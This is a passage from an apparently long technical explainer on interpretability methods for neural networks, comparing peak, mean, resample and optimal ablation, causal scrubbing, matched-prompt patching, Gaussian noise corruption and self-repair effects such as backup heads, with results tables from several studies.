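A replacement value can avoid the gap between two clusters of activations if it comes from inside one of them. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. This value is the midpoint of the fullest bin when the neuron's activations are sorted into narrow bins of equal width. If the toy component output 11 slightly more often than 9, its peak would be about 11 and the final output would stay close to 1.

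The "neurons" in this study are the individual numbers that an attention head computes before writing to the residual stream. Most have values spread symmetrically around zero, so their peak and mean are both close to zero. A minority are centred elsewhere, and some have two peaks, neither at zero.

The researchers ablated randomly chosen neurons in three language models and one image model, 10% at a time, and measured how often each model's top prediction was correct:

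| Model | Neurons ablated | Intact accuracy | Peak | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 60.1% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| OPT 1.3B | 90% | 55.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa Large | 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ViT (images) | 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

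Pochinkov and colleagues reason that any constant removes the same information about the input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from disrupting the model. Li and Janson's optimal constant, the one that gives the lowest loss, follows the same logic.

By this standard, peak ablation did best in Mistral. It also did better than mean ablation in OPT with half the neurons ablated, with a loss of 2.93 against 3.09. Its lead in RoBERTa at 50% was within the margin of error, and the three methods were indistinguishable in the image model. At 90%, peak ablation was the worst of the three in RoBERTa, though every method had ruined the model at that level.

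Peak ablation chooses each neuron's value separately, so the combination may still never occur. For example, two neurons could each have a clear peak but reach it on different inputs. The peak value can also convey specific information. If a neuron distinguishes true statements from false ones and true statements are slightly more common, setting it to its peak will send later layers the signal for "true" on every input.

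## Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one that the component produced on another, randomly drawn input. To apply it to an attention head, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Draw a random input x′ from the reference distribution.
2. Run the unmodified model on x′ and save the head's activation, A(x′).
3. Run the model on the original input x, overwrite A(x) with A(x′), and record the score.
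4. Repeat with new draws and average the scores.

Because x′ has nothing to do with x, the replacement meets Li and Janson's strict definition of an ablation. Unlike mean ablation, resampling averages after running the model, not before:

mean ablation = score of M_A(x, average of A(x′))

resample ablation = average of the score of M_A(x, A(x′))

In the toy model, where a is 9 or 11 and the output is (a − 10)², resampling either swaps one value for the other or leaves it unchanged. The output is 1 either way, so the ablation effect is zero, which is correct. Zero ablation gave an output of 100, and mean ablation gave 0.

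Averaging scores takes more compute than averaging activations, because each draw needs its own run. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 12 draws for its random replacements and a single run for its fixed ones.

As with mean ablation, the choice of token position matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws replacement activations from any position in any of 96 Mary and John prompts. The output of a head that normally picks out a name at the last token may then be replaced with its output at the first word of another sentence. The head does produce that output naturally, but it may be very unusual at the last token.

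Resampling usually changes an activation more than mean ablation does. Both remove the deviation δ(x), but resampling also adds another input's deviation, δ(x′). The two deviations are independent, so the average squared size of the change doubles, and its typical size grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this to explain why resampling did more damage than mean ablation in seven of an image model's 12 blocks and less in none. So a component can look more important under resampling just because the method changes its activation more.

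### Redwood's case for resampling

*Causal scrubbing*, from researchers at Redwood Research, begins with what it means to say that a component doesn't matter. It could mean that the model never uses the component's output. Overwriting the output with enormous numbers would then be harmless, but in practice this would wreck almost any model.

People usually mean the weaker claim that the model may need the component's outputs to stay within their usual range, but that it doesn't matter which output goes with which input. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it keeps the usual distribution of outputs and breaks their connection to the input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model, in which the component always outputs the same number. The researchers see three problems with testing that model instead.

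Zero and mean ablation can move activations off-distribution in an unprincipled way. *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a two-dimensional plot of activations in which both zero and the mean lie away from the points. The claim that a component doesn't matter gives no reason to test the model at either value.

Mean ablation can affect measured performance unpredictably, as in the earlier example of a model that happens to give higher answers when one component is set to its mean. With resample ablation, the component only takes values that occur on real inputs.

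**Removing variation that the model relies on.** Suppose a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, was trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

Suppose M2 outputs +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", with both equally common. Its mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same. The rest of the model responds to either one as it would to dropout, by switching to M3, and still answers correctly. A researcher would conclude that M2 does nothing. Resampling gives M2 the output from another input, which is wrong half the time. Since M2 is still active, the model doesn't switch to M3, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

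The Redwood researchers call this example somewhat unrealistic, and it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model can perform the task without M2, but that isn't evidence about how the model normally gets its answer. Resampling correctly shows that the model uses M2 when M2 is working.

The objection about unpredictable effects seems the most serious of the three, because it applies even when a researcher has asked the right question. But resampling avoids these effects only when the new value also fits with the activations around it.

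### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test a complete explanation of how a model does a task. The explanation matches parts of the model to the steps of a simpler algorithm. If it is correct, many activations should be interchangeable, and the test swaps all of these in the same run.

In Redwood's example, the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two results with "or". Component C and the third number don't matter.

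The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so the hypothesis implies that A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. It also implies that component C's activation can come from any input. If these swaps change the model's performance, something is wrong with the hypothesis.

The full procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random input x.
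2. For each important component that feeds into the current step, draw another input on which the hypothesis gives that component the same value as on x.
3. Treat that new input as the reference for the component's own inputs, and continue in this way back to the start of the network.
4. For the unimportant components that feed into a step, draw one random input and take all their activations from it.
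5. Compute the output from this mixture, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

The result is a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

A hypothesis whose swaps do no harm scores 100%, and one whose swaps leave the model no better than shuffled labels scores 0%.

The Redwood researchers first applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They identified three important heads and proposed what each one reads. Versions of the hypothesis that described only some of these heads in detail scored 84% and 88%, and the full version scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it can fail in more ways.

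They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, this account recovered only 35% of the loss. Several additions, such as letting the head match three tokens in a row instead of one, raised the score to 86%. This is a good result for the method because it showed that a popular explanation left out most of what mattered, and it helped the researchers improve that explanation.

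It remains unclear how good a score of 72% or 86% is. A few months after publication, one author wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers. In a later review, an author described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working on the subject.

### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing can also give a false hypothesis a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small programs whose workings are known.

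One program receives a list of numbers whose last element is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. The correct answer is the sum of the list, but the program adds 2 to it, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last element. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces that element with one from another input:

| Original last element | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
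| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2. With shuffled labels it is about 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the program does use the last element.

The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs. Here the average error is 1 when the last element is +1 and 3 when it is −1, which exposes the problem. Squaring the errors would also expose it in this case, because the mean squared error rises from 4 to 6.

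Another option is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, which differ by 2 in half the runs. The Redwood researchers prefer the average loss because a hypothesis would otherwise have to explain every random quirk in the model's predictions. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain good performance, but the average loss can miss differences like these.

Cancellation is only possible if the model makes mistakes, since an error of zero can't get smaller. In the post's other example, an extreme case, the program has an error of 0.50, the same as with shuffled labels, so there is no performance to recover.

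### Natural values in an unnatural combination

Resampling guarantees that each replacement value is natural, but the value may still be inconsistent with the network's other activations. For example, suppose a second toy model has two components, a and b, that are always equal. Both are 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. The output is a − b, which is always 0.

Replacing a and leaving b alone gives these results:

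| Replacement for a | a − b | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a random input | 0 half the time, otherwise −2 or +2 | 2 |
| Mean (10) | −1 or +1 | 1 |
| Zero | −9 or −11 | 101 |

Resampling does twice as much damage as mean ablation here. Both 9 and 11 are ordinary values for a, but a = 9 never occurs together with b = 11. A large effect could lead a researcher to think that a passes useful information to the output, when the variations in a and b normally cancel out.

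Statisticians know this problem from permutation importance, which measures how much a predictive model relies on one column of a table by shuffling that column. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling can create rows that describe retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) concludes that such methods are misleading when the columns are correlated and the model is flexible. A flexible model could predict almost anything for a retired child, because it was fitted to data with no such cases.

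Taking a and b from the same random input solves the problem in the second toy model, because they then agree again and the output stays at 0. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* likewise copies all the selected attention heads from one example. Causal scrubbing takes the unimportant inputs to each step from one random input, which has a similar effect.

Joint resampling only helps if the researcher groups the right components. The group's resampled activations can also be inconsistent with the activations outside the group, and resampling the whole network jointly would amount to running the model on a different input.

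*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes that matching the mean and covariance of a set of activations doesn't guarantee a natural state. In the toy model, values drawn from a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance would keep a and b equal, but both would often be close to 10, a value that neither ever takes.

Ignoring correlations can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the output is a + b and the correct answer is always 20. The real model outputs 18 or 22, so its mean squared error is 4. If a and b come from separate random inputs, half of the sums are exactly 20, and the error drops to 2. *Causal scrubbing* lists this among its limitations, because a hypothesis can score better by wrongly treating two components as unrelated. This matters in practice because a single run of the bracket test combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

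### Cancelling features in trained models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a real version of the second toy model. Because of massive activations, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the residual stream halfway through GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder can represent that direction with one feature, or with several features that each point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds often used several features, with a different set for each seed.

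Ablating one of these features leaves the remaining parts of the others uncancelled. Delisle and Tan tested how much this mattered by taking the 50 features with the largest zero-ablation effects in each of four models and removing only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. The features looked important mainly because removing them disrupted the cancellation that the autoencoder had created.

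Resampling did not reliably solve the problem of off-distribution activations. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much damage resampling each one caused. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in an autoencoder trained from another seed, since features that reflect something real in the model should reappear. Only 4% had a match when they resampled each feature at every token, compared with 83% when they resampled it only where it was already active and drew only from its nonzero values.

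The difference probably arises because features are rarely active. Ordinary resampling usually replaces an active feature's value with zero, which breaks the cancellation, while replacing it with another nonzero value of similar size leaves most of the cancellation intact. But the same restriction gave a match rate of only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, so it isn't a reliable general fix.

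### Patching from a matched prompt

Researchers usually choose the other input carefully rather than drawing it at random. In matched-prompt patching, the new activation comes from a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study, so it is consistent with the rest of the network's activations in most other respects, such as the topic and grammar of the sentence.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows which ones track the language. An ordinary ablation could affect both kinds of component without distinguishing between them.

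Heimersheim and Nanda also use "resample ablation" for patching from a chosen prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so readers need to check where the replacement activations came from.

Patching can go in either direction. A researcher can insert an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. In denoising, the researcher inserts an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, to see whether this restores the behaviour.

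Noising and denoising can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough on its own, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect.

Matching the prompts doesn't remove every mismatch. In the second toy model, suppose one prompt gives *a* = *b* = 9 and its partner gives *a* = *b* = 11. Patching only *a* from one into the other always produces a squared error of 4, compared with an average of 2 for random draws, which leave *a* unchanged half the time. But with matched prompts the mismatch concerns a known detail, so if a patch has a large effect, the researcher at least knows what kind of information was involved.

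### What the pair of prompts leaves out

Anything that two prompts have in common stays in the patched activation. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader or signal that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

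The choice of pair therefore determines what an experiment can find. Adapted to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Heimersheim and Nanda's options include the following:

| Names in the altered prompt | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | Which name is correct, and its position |
| John, Mary … Mary | Which name is correct, but not its position |
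| Mary, John … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether any name repeats |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of prompt pair matters in GPT-2 small. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, patching found one of the three main "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, patching found all three, along with the two heads that push against the correct name, but missed every other type of head in the circuit. Either kind of pair alone would have given a misleading picture of the mechanism.

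Suitable pairs can also be hard to find. The prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts that met this condition. They kept the numbers in addition and subtraction problems to 250 or less, because the model splits larger numbers into several tokens. Matching a long passage of ordinary text or a chain of reasoning is even harder.

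### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise corruption does not require finding a second prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to investigate where language models store facts. The researcher saves the activations from a normal run, then runs the same prompt again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of its key tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. During this second run, the researcher restores one component's saved activation and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

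Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts on several tasks. In GPT-2 XL, they tested factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the theory that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts. The peak was only a fifth to a half as high with matched prompts, and barely stood out from the other layers.

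The two methods also picked out mostly different attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 45. Four of the heads identified using matched prompts had also been found in earlier, more detailed studies, while the results with noise were erratic.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, and they offer evidence from the Mary and John task. On normal prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda add noise to the second mention of the repeated name, the heads put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

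This split is weak evidence, because it might be a sensible response. If the noise hides which name was repeated, the model has no information that favors either one.

The other result is more convincing. The name movers depend mostly on an earlier group of heads, whose output indicates which name to avoid. Zhang and Nanda restored the normal output of that group and measured the logit difference, scaled so that 0 is its value on the corrupted prompt and 1 is its value on the normal one. With matched prompts it recovered fully, to 1.04, but with noise it reached only 0.49. Noise must have disrupted something else that the name movers depend on. They call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

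Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, matched prompts gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So scaling down the results from noise can't correct for the choice of method. The amount of noise also matters, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less of it, the model may still recover the correct answer.

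### Choosing a method

Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts, with noise only when the tokens can't be aligned or no similar prompt exists. Heimersheim and Nanda go further and advise using patching instead of ablation in most situations, mainly because it gives more control over which information changes, but also because it tends to take the model less far off-distribution. They suggest narrow differences between prompts for exploring a model and a wide range of differences for checking a finished explanation.

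This advice suits questions about how a model chooses between Mary and John better than a search for everything that the behaviour needs.

Heimersheim and Nanda also note that a patch can appear to restore a behaviour partly when it has only broken the model. Suppose the logit difference in favour of Mary is +3 on the normal prompt and −3 on the altered one, where John is the right answer. A patch that breaks the model, so that it no longer prefers either name, moves the difference from −3 to 0, which counts as restoring 50% of the behaviour on the usual scale. They recommend also checking the logit of each name, to see whether Mary's has risen or only John's has fallen.

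## Lost information, false information and compensation in an ablation score

An ablation removes information that the model was using, and the replacement value may also give later layers false information. Both lower the score. Later layers may then compensate for some of the loss, which makes the drop smaller. The result is a single number, so it doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

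Li and Janson distinguish "deletion", the loss of information, from "spoofing", the arrival of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as if it were a different one. For example, if a researcher replaces a name-copying head's activation with one from a prompt about Alice, the model may answer "Alice" when the right answer is "Mary". This error doesn't require any unusual activation, so using natural replacement values doesn't prevent spoofing. A replacement can also contradict the activations around it, so that the model processes the input in a way it never processed anything in training.

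Suppose a model relies on one component to tell which of two equally common inputs it has received, and gives the right label a probability of 99%. If the component's information disappeared and the model responded sensibly, it would give each label 50%. The loss would be about 0.64, measured as the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. Resample ablation instead gives the component its activation from the wrong input half the time. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 4.5. There is no loss the other half of the time, so the average is about 2.25. The component's information is equally absent either way, so the extra 1.6 comes from spoofing, the false information that the replaced activation carries. In Li and Janson's version of this example, the model gives the right label a probability of 100%, and the loss from spoofing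 is infinite.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and replace its activation with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

The loss L measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the intact model's, and the optimal gap is the average loss at a*. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, which is also how the network is trained.

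No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the value a on every input.

1. Any such method draws a replacement A at random, without regard to the input. For a constant, every draw is the same.
2. Take all the runs in which the draw happened to be some value a. Their inputs are still a fair sample of all inputs, because the draw had nothing to do with the input. The average loss over these runs is therefore g(a).
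3. The method's overall loss is the average of g(A) over all draws.
4. By definition, g is never lower than g(a*), so its average can't be lower either.

The optimal gap is therefore never larger than the gap from zero, mean or resample ablation. The proof doesn't cover matched-prompt patching, where the replacement depends on the input and step 2 fails.

In the first toy model, the component's output a is 9 or 11 and the final output is (a − 10)². Fixing a at 9 leaves every final output at 1, so the optimal gap is correctly zero. In the second toy model, a and b are always equal and the output is a − b. Replacing a with the best constant, 10, gives a mean squared error of 1. No constant can cancel both values of b, so the error reflects information that the model needs.

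Each of these methods removes all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal gap to spoofing. But the optimal gap can also include some spoofing. Suppose the later layers in the two-label example treat every value above some threshold as one input and every other value as the other. Then no constant would produce a 50–50 answer, and the best constant would give a loss of 2.25, the same as resampling.

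The mean is the optimal constant if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared distance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which replaces attention heads with constants to make models smaller, derives a similar result from an approximation to the loss. Its best constant is an average of the head's outputs that gives more weight to inputs where the loss is more sensitive to the head, plus a correction for the slope of the loss. If the sensitivity is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel out, the result is the ordinary mean.

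### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared six ways to replace the output of each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on Mary and John prompts. Their matched prompts used the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
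| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

If all of the excess is spoofing, then spoofing makes up at least two thirds of what zero, mean and resample ablation measure for the median component. Li and Janson consider matched prompts the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because most of the replacement fits the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to that of matched prompts, though only modestly closer than the rankings from mean and resample ablation.

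The matched-prompt gap and the optimal gap are close for the median component, but the average matched-prompt gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so the two must differ a lot for some components. For those components, either the new names mislead the model or the optimal constant lets the model reach the answer in another way, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to search for circuits. They describe GPT-2 small as a network of 32,491 connections between components, and their search keeps a small number of these and ablates the rest. With 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under matched-prompt patching, 62% less than the best one under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one under resample ablation.

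Other researchers had already built circuits by hand for this task and for completing a later year. Under the older ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built ones and 70–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss on the names task and 42% less on the years task. Li and Janson count this smaller gap in favour of their method, since the hand-built circuits came from careful study and should include most of what matters.

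Their other test was on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 XL. Instead of adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, they replaced the embeddings with a trained constant. The probability of the right answer was normally 30.6%, and it fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored the normal activations of five neighbouring attention layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

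| Attention layers restored at the last token | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of five | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15–23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The constant shows more clearly which layers matter. The high peak may be partly due to the training, because Li and Janson chose the constant to bring the run with restored layers as close as possible to the normal run. But the middle layers had the same advantage and still recovered almost nothing.

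### Best performance and normal use

The search for a* does not keep it near the component's natural activations. Even among the vectors a head can write, the search will select one far from any natural activation if it gives a lower loss. Li and Janson accept this because they object only to values that give later layers false information.

A more serious concern is that optimal ablation retrains the model slightly. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* notes that deleting a head with a constant output and adding the constant to a later bias gives the same result as keeping the head. Optimal ablation is therefore equivalent to deleting a component and training a bias to compensate.

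This matters little for one head, but a circuit search can train a constant for every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, more than 18,000 numbers in total. These constants carry no information about the input, but they can adapt the remaining circuit to the task. This may be another reason the hand-built circuits came so close to the best ones, since the training could help a mediocre circuit more than a good one. Training constants for randomly chosen circuits of the same size would show how much the training can make up for a poor circuit.

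A component can also be important because the model normally uses it, even if the model could do well without it. In Redwood's dropout example, the optimal constant for module M2 is zero, because that makes the model switch to M3. The optimal gap is then close to zero even though the model normally uses M2, and nearly all the damage from resampling counts as spoofing. But M2 can mislead the model only because the model relies on it, so spoofing can be good evidence of what the model responds to, even though it distorts a measurement of lost information.

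### Use and criticism since 2024

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to test whether optimal ablation helps a fast search method find better circuits. Their score measures how much circuits of many sizes differ in behaviour from the full model. A score of zero is best, and random circuits score between 0.72 and 0.75 on these tasks.

| Model and task | Matched prompts | Mean | Optimal |
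|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Matched prompts did best in all three of these tests, while optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation in two and better in the third. The comparison favours matched prompts because Mueller and colleagues also used them to score the circuits. Li and Janson recommend training the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues trained them beforehand because joint training took too much computation.

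They also tested the methods on a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly how well each method picked out the right connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73. The advantage of matched prompts disappeared when the score no longer depended on them, but optimal ablation still didn't beat mean ablation.

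Computation time is another obstacle to using optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues found the method too slow for their larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it as an alternative to zero ablation but uses mean ablation to check its results.

Optimal ablation is better suited to simplifying models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) turns transformers into readable programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformers can compute. Before translating a model, the researchers prune it with optimal ablation, using one constant per component across all token positions. They want a smaller model that behaves the same way, so it is fine if the constants help the remaining parts do that.

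*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into parts and requires that the output stay almost the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is wholly or partly missing. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers try random ones and ones they optimise to do as much damage as possible. This standard is much stricter than a small optimal gap, which requires only one harmless replacement.

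### Backup heads

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for a task. They doubt that this matters for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues had already found something of this kind in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. When a researcher ablates the three name mover heads, eight backup name movers take over much of their function.

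In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the three name movers changed the original logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing one group at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both, because the backups compensate when the name movers are ablated, and the name movers still work when only the backups are ablated.

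The researchers looked for backups by measuring the effect of each head twice:

growth = effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers − effect of ablating it in the intact model

They then ranked all the heads by growth. A known backup ranked above a head that isn't one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

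Another experiment confirmed that the top-ranked heads do the repairing. The researchers removed the name movers but held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell sharply.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout might explain the backups. *The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

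The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, if nothing else changes. Its total effect is the drop in that logit after ablation, including any changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because an ablation can also damage later layers that use the missing output.

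In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

The MLP response can look like repair even when no other component takes over the ablated head's function. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

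These experiments used resample ablation, with activations from 15 other prompts. The researchers preferred it to zero ablation because a resampled activation is more likely to have natural properties, such as a few very large values. They could also choose which prompts to draw from, and so keep fixed any input features that might otherwise confuse the results. Because single draws varied widely, they averaged over several. Compensation is harder to dismiss as a reaction to zeros when it appears with natural replacement values, although these values could still conflict with the rest of the prompt.

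### How much normalisation contributes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text and after ablating single heads instead of whole layers. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

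Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they ablated many of the later heads in several models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring importance, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect.

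Some self-repair happened even when no later head or MLP could respond. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. If this multiplies everything by r, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and r = 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% increase in scale therefore hides more than a third of the head's contribution.

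Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributes most. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were often extreme, and they treat the result as a rough indication. In their discussion, they also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

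The choice of replacement also affects how often normalisation amplifies the rest of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Most of the remaining self-repair came from later heads and MLPs, and a few neurons often accounted for much of the MLPs' share. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so researchers can't simply list a model's repair neurons and switch them off. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens.

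### Normal function or a reaction to an unusual state

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism. After finding the effect of normalisation, they warned that many other cases of self-repair might also be side effects of putting the model in a state that no input produces. It is hard to see why training would favour real backup components, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training updates sometimes break a component, so a network that can tolerate this learns better.

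Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation, in which each layer corrects errors that remain in the provisional answer in the residual stream. Several heads might then be able to correct the same error, and the earliest one usually does. If a researcher ablates that head, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, so the later head can correct it.

The backup name movers fit this account. They copy names on some ordinary text, and they start copying them on the Mary and John task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, the backups are ordinary name-copying heads rather than spares, and they usually act after the name movers have already copied the name. But the account doesn't cover everything. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that models don't repair the loss of heads that copy repeated patterns, perhaps because no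 other head does that job.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensating parts switch on after an ablation or were already responding before it. On their true-or-false task, they lowered the dose of the one or two main neurons in steps from 1 (unchanged) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict. A part that switches on should stay flat and then rise suddenly. A part that always responds to the signal should follow a straight line:

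contribution = baseline + slope × dose

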